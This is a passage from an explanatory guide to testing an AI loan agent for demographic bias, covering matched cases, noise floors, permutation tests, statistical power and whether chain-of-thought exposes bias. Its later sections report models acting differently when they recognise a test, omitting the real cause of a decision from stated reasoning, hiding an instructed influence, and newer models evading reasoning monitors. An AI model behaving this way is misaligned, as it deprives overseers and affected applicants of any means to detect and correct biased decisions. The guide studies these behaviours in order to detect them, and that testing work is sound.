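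The atlas gives a reason to test how the loan agent communicates with applicants. In 20 scenarios that offered a formal and an informal channel, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal one 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian characters. An agent with the same bias might phone some Native American and Pacific Islander applicants instead of writing to them, leaving them with less evidence for an appeal. A lender could list choices like this, rank them by their consequences and by how often the agent makes them, and ask people from the affected groups what is missing. Software can also search for untested biases.

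### Choosing the cases

Real loan files include the messy details an agent will encounter in use. But they contain private information, and they may reveal the applicant's group in places a tester overlooks, such as a donation to a church on a bank statement. If the tester changes the name on such a file, the new name may suggest a different group than the donation does.

Invented cases avoid these problems but can leave out too much. Morla and colleagues used profiles of 40 to 75 words with no pronouns, ages or locations. A lending practitioner rated the loan profiles 4.33 out of 5 for realism but only 2.92 for having enough information to decide. The researchers also found that they had built several profiles around a debt limit of 43% of income, which a US mortgage rule had dropped in 2021.

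Other researchers have combined the two approaches. Bertrand and Mullainathan altered real résumés. They used résumés from Boston as templates for Chicago and vice versa, and replaced the schools and employers. For *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) wrote requests for financial help by hand to keep a language model's biases out of them, and used almost 1.3 million real fundraising appeals as a guide to length and content. A lender with its own files should probably alter them, then add invented cases for situations the files rarely contain.

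The set should include many applications near the agent's cut-off, where a small bias can change the decision. Claude Haiku approved 93.8% of the loan applications that Morla and colleagues wrote to be borderline, while a small Llama model approved 56.0% of them. The tester therefore has to find each agent's cut-off, for example by submitting a file without a name and raising the income in small steps until the decision changes.

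A flip rate measured on borderline cases overstates the share of real applicants the bias would affect. If the agent flips its decision in 12% of borderline cases and in no others, and a fifth of real applicants are borderline, the rate among all applicants is 2.4%.

The lender should also hold some cases back from its engineers. If they keep adjusting the agent's instructions until it passes a known set, the agent may still fail on new applications. Public cases can also end up in a model's training text. Morla and colleagues kept 36 profiles private and published a hash of each, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the profile, so outsiders can later check that nobody has swapped the cases. The private profiles also carry a unique string of characters called a canary. If a model reproduces the string, it was probably trained on the benchmark's files, though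 this check can miss a model trained on a paraphrase.

### Adding realistic detail

A model can pass a simple test and fail a more realistic one. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models whether to interview job candidates whose names signalled race and sex. They tried four instructions against bias, including a reminder of discrimination law. In simple tests, the instructions kept the gaps in interview rates between groups close to zero.

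The researchers then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some versions, they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The instructions against bias stayed in place, but gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared. For one model, Mistral Small, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's company description made little difference.

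The effects were hard to predict. Three commercial models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they were given Meta's description and asked for a yes-or-no answer. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed the gaps, but telling the models to be highly selective brought them back. The gaps may have returned partly because the cut-off changed, which can bring more candidates close to it. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone under the selective instruction, so the researchers had to use an older model for that test.

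They also tried changing the inside of four open models. A model represents text as lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for inputs with each group's signals, and used the difference between the averages, after rescaling, to find a direction associated with race. They did the same for sex. They then changed each activation v to

v − (v · u − b)u,

where u is the direction, v · u is the activation's position along it, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If Black candidates averaged 4 on this scale and White candidates averaged 2, the edit would put every candidate at 3.

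The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every case and less than 1 point in most, even though the directions came from separate, invented examples. It also worked when the researchers replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni network. Without the edit, the models favoured candidates linked to historically Black colleges. The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than half a point for two of the models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two.

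This is good evidence that an instruction to ignore race can fail, and that the information it is supposed to block remains inside the model. But the study covers hiring and models from 2025, and a bank can make the edit only if it has access to the model's internals. The lesson for testing applies more widely, so the loan agent should be tested on matched cases with the bank's full policy manual, its real tools and any instruction about how selective to be.

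### Models that recognise a test

The employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment didn't know they were being tested, but a language model may recognise a test, particularly when it sees several applications that are identical except for the names. Lukk had 14 models divide $10,000 among people asking for help. The racial gap was $36 when the requests differed only in the names, and $121 when they also described different situations, which disguised the purpose of the test.

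Lukk built the disguised sets so that the effect of race could still be separated from the merits of each request. Over the whole test, each racial group appeared equally often with each situation, although no single set contained identical requests. Vohra and Ravikiran used a similar design in which models ranked applicants. Without the disguise, the models ranked identical applications equally every time. When asked an open question about the purpose of a disguised set, the models described it as a bias test only 2% of the time.

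The models may have tied the applicants to hide a preference, or because equal ranks are a reasonable answer to otherwise identical applications. They also ranked applicants equally every time when the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood, but they usually described these sets as bias tests too, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Other evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, found that prompts resembling a test of gender bias changed the measured bias. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that telling models they were being evaluated greatly reduced bias in almost all of them, though this bias came from the models' own values rather than from anyone's race or sex. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites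 a study in which models that said they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise would. Recognising a test could also make results look worse than normal behaviour, since *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that a model may misbehave when it notices that its actions have no real consequences.

Submitting each copy separately removes the most obvious sign of a test, but a 60-word profile still doesn't look like a real mortgage file. The tester can mix full-length matched files into a batch of ordinary ones, then repeat some of the matched files with a notice that this is a test of bias. If the notice reduces the flip rate, the results without it are probably closer to how the agent will behave at work. If the flip rate stays the same, the agent may have already recognised the test, or recognising it may not affect its decisions.

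## Separating bias from random variation

In the invented test of the loan agent, changing the name changed the decision in 6 of 50 applications. Before attributing those changes to the name, the tester has to find out how often the decision changes when the name stays the same.

### Why identical files get different answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software running it then picks one, usually partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If the model gives "approve" a 70% probability and "refer" a 30% probability, two runs on the same file will give different answers 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7).

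Repeated runs often differ even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token. This happens because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. For example, if a computer that keeps three significant figures adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right, it gets 1,000, because 1,004 rounds back to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,010.

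Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the order in which the hardware adds numbers depends on the batch's size, as *LLM-42* (2026) explains. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) adds that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but users don't control which batch their request lands in. The resulting tiny numerical differences matter when the top two tokens are nearly tied, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026). After one token changes, everything the model writes next may change too, and an agent may run a different search or call a different tool.

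Engineers can remove this source of variation, but doing so reduces server throughput. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that in 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs from 1,000 runs of one model, with throughput about 61.5% lower. Another team later cut the loss to about 34%.

Most testers have to accept some random variation. When Morla and colleagues resubmitted identical profiles for AgentFairBench, a small Llama model at temperature 0 returned the same score 97.3% of the time. Claude Haiku, whose temperature they couldn't set, returned the same score only 34.8% of the time.

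### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is the variation in an agent's output when a tester resubmits an identical case. For a yes-or-no decision, it is the share of pairs of identical runs that disagree. If the loan agent approves a file in 9 of 10 runs, 9 of the 45 possible pairs include the one denial, so the floor for that file is 9/45, or 20%.

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured floors for clinical agents with FairMedAgent, a test system that takes a model through triage, ordering tests, reassessing the patient, prescribing and writing up the visit. They ran 16 invented cases ten times each on Claude Haiku 4.5 and recorded six yes-or-no decisions per run. Although the cases were identical between runs, 8.7% of pairs disagreed.

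The noise floor was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. The instructions gave no criteria for that caution, so the model may have interpreted a vague question differently each time. All ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision. The noise came from a minority of close calls, and a good test of bias deliberately includes many of those.

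Floors also varied widely between models:

| Model | Floor at default settings | Floor at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet | 6.7% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.5% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.5% | 0% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 23.7% | 2.7% |

A seventh model, accessed through a commercial server, still gave different answers in 2.3% of pairs at temperature 0. So a tester can't use another model's noise floor or assume that the floor is zero at temperature 0.

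The tester should also use the settings the bank will use, rather than lowering the temperature for the test. Suppose the loan agent, at its working settings, approves a file 52% of the time under one name and 48% under another. At temperature 0, it could approve every copy with the first name and none with the second, making a four-point gap look like a 100-point gap. Taking a majority vote over five runs cut Haiku's floor from 8.7% to 5.3%, but that lower floor applies to the working agent only if the bank also uses majority voting.

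### Why a flip rate near the floor proves little

It is tempting to subtract the floor from the flip rate and call the remainder bias. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why this misleads. Let p be the chance of approval under name A and q the chance under name B. One run of each disagrees with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)².

The first term on the right is the average of the two floors. Only the last term comes from bias, and it is a square. If p is 50% and q is 40%, the floors are 50% and 48%, which average 49%, and the flip rate is 50%. A ten-point bias raises the flip rate by only one point, so a flip rate equal to the floor is not evidence of fairness.

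The direction of the flips is more informative. If the name has no effect, a pair with different decisions is equally likely to favour either name, so the tester can treat the flips as fair coin tosses (the exact McNemar test). In the loan example, five flips favoured the White name and one favoured the Black name. Six fair tosses split at least that unevenly 22% of the time, so chance could easily explain the result. With ten times as many applications and the same proportions, the split would be 50 to 10, and the probability of a split at least that uneven by chance would be less than one in a million.

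A small pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues shows how a tester could mistake random variation for bias without measuring how often decisions change by chance. When the researchers described the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, 6 of 24 decisions changed. When they kept the description the same, 5 of 24 changed.

The pilot also produced a misleading result. The decision about controlled drugs flipped in three of four cases for two of the patient descriptions, which seemed high compared with the noise floor from the larger study. The researchers discarded the comparison after finding that the reference runs had used a reworded instruction at the prescribing step. The rewording also affected the runs that kept the description the same, so their 5 changes in 24 don't measure noise alone. The researchers now recommend running all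 the versions in a single random order, so that an unannounced update to a hosted model doesn't affect one group more than another.

### Irrelevant details in psychiatric risk scores

In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) tested whether facts of little or no medical relevance change a patient's predicted risk of being hospitalized. They invented 50 patients with 15 relevant characteristics each, then added as many as 50 details, five at a time, such as eye color, pet preference and whether the person likes chocolate. Four models scored every version five times under each of four differently worded instructions, for a total of 44,000 runs.

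The researchers averaged the five runs and measured how far the average had moved from the same patient's score without the extra details. They conclude that irrelevant details made the scores less stable across all models and instructions, but by the strict threshold they set, the scores drifted further as details accumulated in only 8 of the 16 combinations of model and instructions: all four for GPT-4o mini, three for Llama 3.3, one for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

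The largest jump came with the first five details, but some of it may be noise. The starting point is zero because the researchers compare the original score with itself. But two averages of five runs will rarely match exactly, even for an identical file. If single scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the two averages will typically differ by about 2.5 points even with no real effect. A second batch of runs on the original file would have shown how much of the jump to discount. The later drift is better evidence of a real effect, since this kind of noise should be about the same at each step.

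Some of the models' itemised scores also counted irrelevant details as medical evidence, lowering the risk for giving blood and raising it for having a driving licence. If such details are more common in one group than another, they could produce a gap between groups, but Panda and colleagues didn't check whether the instability affected some groups more than others.

### The error in AgentFairBench's first draft

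Even with a noise floor, a tester can make the wrong comparison. AgentFairBench produces six scores for each profile, one for each combination of race and sex. In their first draft, Morla and colleagues compared the gap between the highest and lowest scores with the difference between two runs on an identical profile. The gap was about 2.4 times as large, which they interpreted as substantial bias.

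The gap between the highest and lowest results tends to grow as you compare more results, even if the bias stays the same. If you roll six dice, for example, the gap between the highest and lowest will usually be larger than if you roll two, because another roll can widen the range but never shrink it.

To find the average range, take any point x on the score scale and let F be the chance that a single score falls at or below x. With k scores, the point lies inside their range unless all of them fall on the same side of it. The chance that it lies inside is therefore 1 − Fᵏ − (1 − F)ᵏ, and adding this up over every x gives the average range. For scores that follow a bell curve, the results in standard deviations are:

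| Number of scores | Average range | Ratio to the two-score range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.128 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.693 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2.059 | 1.82 |
| 6 | 2.534 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 3.078 | 2.73 |

If a model's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 5 points, two runs differ by 5.6 points on average. Across six runs, the gap between the highest and lowest scores averages 12.7 points, or 2.25 times as much, even with no bias. An observed gap of 13.5 points across six runs is therefore only 1.07 times the average gap from random variation. Comparing it with the two-run average would make it look like 2.4 times the noise.

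The same thing happens with yes-or-no decisions. If a model approves 10% of the time at random, two copies disagree in 18% of cases (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Six copies fail to all agree in 47% of cases (1 − 0.1⁶ − 0.9⁶), or 2.6 times as often.

The simplest correction is to multiply the two-run difference by 2.25 before comparing it with a six-group spread. Morla and colleagues prefer to build a six-run noise floor from the model's actual noise, because real scores may not follow a bell curve. They also keep the noise for each profile separate, since a model's scores may vary between runs for one candidate and not another. In their later data, 32 of 40 results exceeded the floor in the faulty comparison, but only 10 did in the corrected one.

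### The shuffling test

A spread shows how far apart the scores are, but it can't show whether the same group keeps coming last. Morla and colleagues test for that by shuffling the group labels:

1. Average each group's scores over all the profiles, and subtract the lowest average from the highest.
2. Within each profile, shuffle the labels at random, so that the score for the White man's copy might now count as the Hispanic woman's.
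3. Calculate the gap between the highest and lowest averages again.
4. Repeat the shuffling 10,000 times.
5. Count the shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by 10,001.

A permutation test shuffles the group labels to estimate a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the labels had no effect. Shuffling labels only within each profile ensures that differences in merit between candidates can't be mistaken for differences between groups. The test doesn't assume that the scores are normally distributed.

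A smaller example with two groups shows what the test picks up:

| Application | Group A's score | Group B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 70 |
| 2 | 55 | 54 |
| 3 | 83 | 81 |
| 4 | 62 | 61 |
| 5 | 90 | 89 |
| 6 | 47 | 45 |

Group A's average is 1.3 points higher. Of the 64 (2⁶) ways to keep or swap the labels, only the real arrangement and its exact reverse give a gap that large, so the p-value is 2/64, or 0.03. If A had instead scored 10 points higher three times and 10 points lower three times, the typical spread would be much larger, but the averages would match and the p-value would be 1.

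The test can't use the spread between a profile's highest and lowest scores, because shuffling labels within the profile doesn't change that spread.

### What AgentFairBench found

The full study covers 7,909 decisions by four models: Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet, Claude Fable and Llama 3.1 8B. Haiku and Llama made hiring, lending and triage decisions under five sets of instructions. These told the model to decide directly, to apply the criteria uniformly, to reason step by step, to simulate a panel of two reviewers, or to say whether it wanted more information. The reported results for Sonnet and Fable cover only hiring, with the direct and panel instructions. The researchers used 24 profiles for hiring and 12 each for lending and triage, and ran each version two or three times.

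That makes 34 combinations of model, domain and instruction. After correction for the number of tests, the shuffling test found a consistent group order in four of them, all in hiring. None of the ten lending results or ten triage results survived. Two other combinations had spreads clearly above the corrected floor:

| Model and task | Instruction | Spread divided by six-run floor | Corrected p-value from shuffling |
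|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, hiring | Decide directly | 0.97 | 0.003 |
| Llama, hiring | Decide directly | 0.79 | 0.005 |
| Fable, hiring | Simulate a panel | 0.99 | 0.011 |
| Sonnet, hiring | Simulate a panel | 0.90 | 0.042 |
| Llama, hiring | Reason step by step | 1.89 | 0.667 |
| Llama, lending | Ask for more information | 2.40 | 1.000 |

The two statistics give different results because they measure different things. In the first four rows, one group scored slightly lower often enough to show up in the averages, but the shift was too small to widen the spread beyond ordinary noise. In the last two rows, the scores were far apart, but no group scored consistently higher. Those two ratios are also unreliable because Llama's scores hardly varied on some profiles, and dividing by so little variation can make a ratio very large. The plausible range for the lending ratio is 1.22 to 13.83.

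In all four surviving results, the lowest scores went to names that suggest a White man, the opposite of what Bertrand and Mullainathan found with human employers. The gap between the highest and lowest groups was 1.4 to 2.7 points on a 100-point scale. In one of the four, Sonnet made direct hiring decisions and advanced 50.0% of White men and 64.6% of Black women, an impact ratio of 0.77.

The direction calls for caution because the shuffling test detects that the labels matter but doesn't identify which group is worst off. Two more results for Haiku narrowly missed significance, but White men came last in one and Black men came last in the other, which had the largest gap in the study.

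Morla and colleagues point out that White men came last in both the original 12 hiring profiles and the 12 added later, with a p-value of 0.028, or one in 36. That is the probability that a group named beforehand would come last both times by chance. The probability that some group would do so is one in six, which makes the result much weaker evidence.

An apparent difference between groups can also come from a single name. Young and Matthews found that one model seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's. Nearly all of the difference came from Greg Baker, one of their two names for White men. The average difference fell from 0.13 points to 0.01 when measured against the other name, Todd Walsh. In AgentFairBench, removing any one name changed the average spread by at most 3.3 points, but five names per group are too few to completely separate the effects of the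 names from those of the groups.

Adding instructions didn't steadily increase the spread. The clearest exception was Llama in lending, where the ratio rose from 0.88 with the panel to 2.40 when it could ask for more information, though the 0.88 comes from a model with almost no noise. The study can't show whether real scaffolds amplify bias, because each "scaffold" it tested was a single call to the model with a different instruction.

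### How small an effect a test can detect

The lending and triage results don't show that the models were fair. Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Morla and colleagues estimated it by simulating a penalty for one of the six groups, with its size in standard deviations of the model's own noise:

| Profiles | Runs of each | Power for a penalty of 0.8 | Power for a penalty of 0.5 |
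|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 77% | 33% |
| 12 | 3 | 92% | 48% |
| 24 | 2 | 98% | 66% |
| 36 | 3 | 97% or more | 97% |

Most of Haiku's lending and triage results came from three runs, so a large penalty would probably have shown up, but a moderate one would have been missed about half the time. Llama had only two runs, so its results rule out less. Haiku also approved nearly all the borderline loans, which left little room for a name to change the decision. For a follow-up, the researchers recommend 36 profiles with three runs each. Cost shouldn't be an obstacle, since they paid about $2.20 for 1,080 calls to Haiku.

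For a comparison of two groups, Young and Matthews use a formula that a lender can work out on paper:

smallest detectable difference = 2.80 × s / √n.

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences between matched copies, and n is the number of cases. The factor of 2.80 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. Suppose the loan agent's proposed interest rates differ between copies with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. With 50 applications, the test can detect an average gap of about 0.12 points. Detecting half that gap takes 200 applications.

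The formula needs the number of cases, not the number of calls. Running one application 100 times shows precisely how the agent treats that application, but gives little evidence of how it treats others. Young and Matthews had only six cases in part of their study. Even if all six had favoured the same group, the p-value could not have been lower than 2/64, or 0.031, which is too high to remain significant after correcting for the seven comparisons they made.

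Yes-or-no decisions need especially large samples, because only pairs that disagree can show the direction of any bias. Bellibatlu and colleagues calculate that, with a disagreement floor of 8.7%, a tester needs 289 cases to expect 25 pairs that disagree.

### Correcting for many comparisons

A tester who compares six groups across four decisions and several instructions will find some apparent bias by chance. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons in the larger part of their study. At a 5% threshold, that many tests could produce up to 69 false alarms on average. They found 25 results below the threshold, and none remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study.

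The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 34 tests, a result needs a p-value below 0.0015. Holm's version applies that limit to the smallest p-value, then divides the original threshold by 33 for the next, by 32 for the one after, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its limit. Both methods are meant to keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%.

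The Benjamini–Hochberg method allows some false alarms but limits their expected share of the findings. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold, which is its rank divided by the number of tests, times 0.05. With 34 tests, the threshold for the fourth-smallest is 4/34 × 0.05, or about 0.0059. AgentFairBench uses this method, which suits a search for problems to investigate further.

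The choice of what to count affects how many results survive. Morla and colleagues' original plan would have counted some overlapping sets of hiring profiles twice, and six results would have survived. They changed the rule after noticing the overlap, which left four. A stricter method would leave three. They report all three counts, and a lender that changes its plan after seeing data should likewise report the count under each method.

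### Getting by with fewer queries

Testers can't always run more cases. An outside auditor may have a limited number of queries, and one run of a full agent may involve dozens of searches and tool calls. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of cases needed by using the answers so far to choose each new batch.

The method trains two small models to imitate the system under test. Both must fit the answers already collected, but one is trained to show the largest possible gap between groups and the other the smallest. The true gap should lie between the two. The auditor then queries the system on the cases where the two models' answers differ most, retrains the models, and repeats until the range is narrow enough.

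The researchers measured how much better a system ranks cases correctly for one group than for another. This table compares their method with ordinary sampling balanced across groups:

| System and permitted error | Their method | Balanced sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech detector, 0.02 | 144 queries | 5,956 queries |
| Hate-speech detector, 0.05 | 80 queries | 452 queries |
| GPT-4.1 mini identifying professions, 0.02 | 340 queries | 1,748 queries |
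| GPT-4.1 mini identifying professions, 0.05 | 148 queries | 212 queries |

The 41-fold saving in the first row is for a detector that the researchers had deliberately given a severe bias. With the commercial model, the saving was about fivefold at the tight setting and small at the loose one. For roughly the first 100 queries to that model, their method did worse than ordinary sampling.

A lender would need the correct answer for every case, such as whether each borrower repaid, and a lot of computing to keep retraining the imitators. Hartmann and colleagues measured gaps in ranking, not flipped decisions between matched copies, and they didn't test lending or triage. With matched cases, which the tester can invent and run at little expense, adding more cases is usually easier.

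### Reporting a null result

A finding of no significant bias could mean that the agent is fair or that the test was too weak to detect bias. Young and Matthews avoid this ambiguity by testing whether each difference is small enough to ignore. They chose a margin of one point on a ten-point pain scale, half the change that matters clinically, and checked whether the plausible range for each difference fell entirely within it. For pain ratings, every range did. On the 50 cases written by a clinician, 237 of 238 differences also fell within a quarter of a point.

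The results for opioids were less conclusive. With six cases, the researchers' first study couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often the models recommended a strong opioid. They say the study found no evidence of a difference but didn't show that there was none.

A lender should choose its margin before it sees the data, and should also show that its test can detect bias. Morla and colleagues checked their software by running it on a dummy model that took 25 points off Black women's scores. The software detected the penalty, but because the penalty was so large, this is little evidence that it would detect a small one.

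Suppose a lender tests its loan agent on 200 matched pairs of applications and sets a limit of 3 percentage points on the gap in approval rates. The agent approves only the White-named copy in 11 pairs and only the Black-named copy in 9. The lender should report the model's version and settings, the number of cases and runs, and every comparison it made. It should then summarize the result in terms like these: "The decision changed in 10% of pairs, and in 9% when we resubmitted identical files. White-named applicants had a 1-point higher approval rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 points lower to 5 points higher. The test is inconclusive because it can't exclude a gap above our 3-point limit." With 1,000 pairs and the same rate of changed decisions, the margin of error would shrink from about 4 points either way to about 2.

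## Checking whether the agent's stated reasons reveal the bias

Matched tests can take hundreds of runs and still be inconclusive. Reading the agent's explanation seems quicker. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the loan agent wrote that taxi drivers from a certain country exaggerate their earnings, an underwriter or a second model could step in before the refusal went out.

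This hope has a technical basis. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that nearly all leading models share a design that requires them to use written text as working memory for long reasoning. A model therefore has to write down part of any complicated plan. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that the text often reflects a model's high-level reasoning but isn't guaranteed to.

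The argument is weaker for bias, because an agent doesn't need a long plan to mark someone down for their name. A biased refusal also looks like any other refusal, so the reasoning may be the only clue in the file. Monitoring can fail in that situation, according to *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026).

### A search for factors the model doesn't mention

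Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automated pipeline to find "unverbalized biases". A factor counts as one if changing it shifts a model's yes-or-no decisions in one direction by more than chance would explain, and if it appears as a justification in the model's reasoning in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision flipped. "Bias" here means any systematic shift, including one that a lender might be able to defend.

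The pipeline works like this:

1. Software sorts the applications into ten clusters, and a language model reads three from each and proposes factors that might sway a decision. It never sees the tested model's answers.
2. Another model writes two copies of each application for each factor, such as one in flawless English and one full of grammatical errors.
3. A third model checks up to 100 pairs per factor for other differences, and the factor survives only if at least 75% of the pairs are clean. This removed 235 of 556 factors. Résumé length went, for example, because the longer résumés also listed more achievements.
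4. The tested model decides the original applications. Any factor that its reasoning cites in more than 30% of them drops out.
5. The tested model decides both copies of 200 applications, then of more at each stage. Each time, the pipeline checks which way the flips went and whether the reasoning cited the factor.

Checking repeatedly gives chance more opportunities to produce a false alarm, so the pipeline demands much stronger evidence early on. With 100 factors, the Bonferroni limit for each is a p-value of 0.0005. The limit at each stage is

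2 × (1 − Φ(z/√t)),

where t is the share of the applications used so far, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is 3.48, which makes the limit 0.0005 when t is 1. Halfway through the data, a factor has to reach a p-value below one in a million. The pipeline also abandons a factor once its estimated chance of ever reaching significance falls below 1%. Stopping early saved about a third of the cost. The whole study came to $5,043, or about $97 for each bias it reported.

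The researchers tested seven models on 1,336 résumés, 2,500 invented loan applications and 1,500 invented university applications. The table gives the number of models with an unmentioned bias and its size in percentage points of the acceptance rate:

| Favoured applicants | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 models, 2.8–5.1 | 5 models, 1.5–2.8 | 3 models, 2.6–6.0 |
| Racial or ethnic minorities | 5 models, 2.7–5.1 | 2 models, 2.0–6.0 | 4 models, 2.6–5.8 |
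| Religious minorities | None | 1 model, 3.7 | None |
| Writers of correct English | None | 3 models, 2.1–4.8 | None |
| Writers with a formal tone | None | 2 models, 3.3–4.4 | None |
| Spanish speakers | 1 model, 4.0 | None | None |

Every gender bias favoured women and every racial bias favoured minorities, as Karvonen and Marks also found. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected the models, but they have no direct evidence for this. The preference for correct English matters for the loan agent because it could count against recent immigrants.

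A factor can affect decisions even where the table lists "None." In a follow-up test of the hiring task, correct English raised the interview rate by 21.5 points, but the pipeline didn't count it because the reasoning cited it 79% of the time. Grok 4.1 Fast had the fewest unmentioned biases partly because it cited race so often. For one racial factor in admissions, it cited race in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan cases, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. The pipeline counts this as citing the factor, even though the background may still have influenced the decision.

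### How solid the findings are

To check the pipeline, the researchers gave one model hidden instructions to favour or penalise certain applicants. The pipeline caught 34 of the 40 biases that the model was told to conceal, and correctly set aside all 40 that it was told to state openly. The test shows that the pipeline can find a strong planted bias, but it doesn't give a false-alarm rate, because no run used a model known to be unbiased.

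Five repeats of the loan test on one model never produced contradictory results. A preference for women appeared in all five, but a preference for ethnic minorities appeared in only two. The results also depended on how the copies were rewritten. When the researchers generated the hiring copies three times for Gemma 3 12B, one version of the gender effect was 2.0, 2.0 and 0.2 points.

The headline count of 52 biases includes overlapping versions of the same bias. For example, four of them are versions of Claude Sonnet 4's preference for women in hiring. Only 35 of the 52 have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero, even though all 52 passed a much stricter test. This is probably because the interval formula treats the two copies of an application as unrelated samples, which makes the intervals too wide.

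The effect sizes that Arcuschin and colleagues report may well be too high, because a factor is more likely to pass their strict thresholds when chance has exaggerated its effect. They call the sizes lower bounds because the thresholds screen out borderline findings. The checks for unwanted differences and for cited reasons also rely on language models. The model that judged whether the reasoning cited a factor agreed with human annotators 84% of the time, and its errors mostly hid real findings rather than creating false ones.

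### Why an explanation can omit the cause

In one pair from the loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed an application from a janitor who earned $156,564, had a credit score of 567 and wanted to borrow $115,486 to buy a motorcycle. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model refused the loan, citing a suspiciously high income for a janitor and possible fraud. When it described him as African American, the model approved the loan, citing his strong income. Across 1,490 applications, Claude favoured the minority version by 6 points, but it cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the pairs in which its decision changed.

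A single pair could differ by chance, but this one shows how stated reasons can omit a bias. The refusal follows reasonably from the suspicion of fraud, and the suspicion rests on a fact in the file, but the text omits why the model treated only one of the two copies as suspicious. The written reasoning can therefore contribute to the decision without revealing the bias that shaped that reasoning.

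Training a model to reason at length may not make it more likely to disclose its biases. Arcuschin and colleagues compared two models built on the same base, one of them trained to reason, and found that on the loan task each had three biases it didn't mention. Reasoning models did better in earlier research they cite, acknowledging a planted hint, such as a professor's suggested answer, 59% of the time, compared with 7% for other models. A hint in the prompt is probably easier to report than a preference learned during training.

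Telling a model to hide an influence on its answers can make bias harder to detect. The researchers told GPT-3.5, an old model, to answer a political questionnaire as a Republican. Its rate of agreement with the statements rose by 19 points, and its reasoning mentioned the role 18% of the time. When they also told it to hide the role, the mentions stopped, but agreement still rose by 23 points. A bank that orders its loan agent never to mention race or nationality could similarly remove the evidence of bias from the agent's stated reasons without removing the bias from its decisions.

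Newer models give less reason for confidence in this check. An earlier OpenAI study found that reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their chains of thought, even when told that someone was monitoring them. But in December 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). According to figures published by the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 (2026) in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning on request,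 though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

AISI was studying agents that evade controls, so its tests don't measure how often a model hides a reason for refusing a loan. They do weaken the argument that models need to write out their reasoning as a form of working memory. Weighing a mortgage application is probably easier than a 40-minute competition problem, so a current model may do much of it without writing anything down. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that takes long reasoning. An explanation that cites nationality is worth acting on, but one that doesn't mention it is weak evidence that nationality played no part.

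### Logs, replays and probes

Besides an agent's reasoning, a tester can examine its input, actions, final output and internal activations, which *Monitoring monitorability* lists as things a monitor can observe.

The agent's actions are the easiest to record. A useful log contains the retrieved documents, every search, every tool call with its response, and anything the agent took from memory. The bank can usually keep this log without access to the model's internals, because everything in it passes through the scaffold. If a vendor runs the agent, the bank needs to get the log from the vendor.

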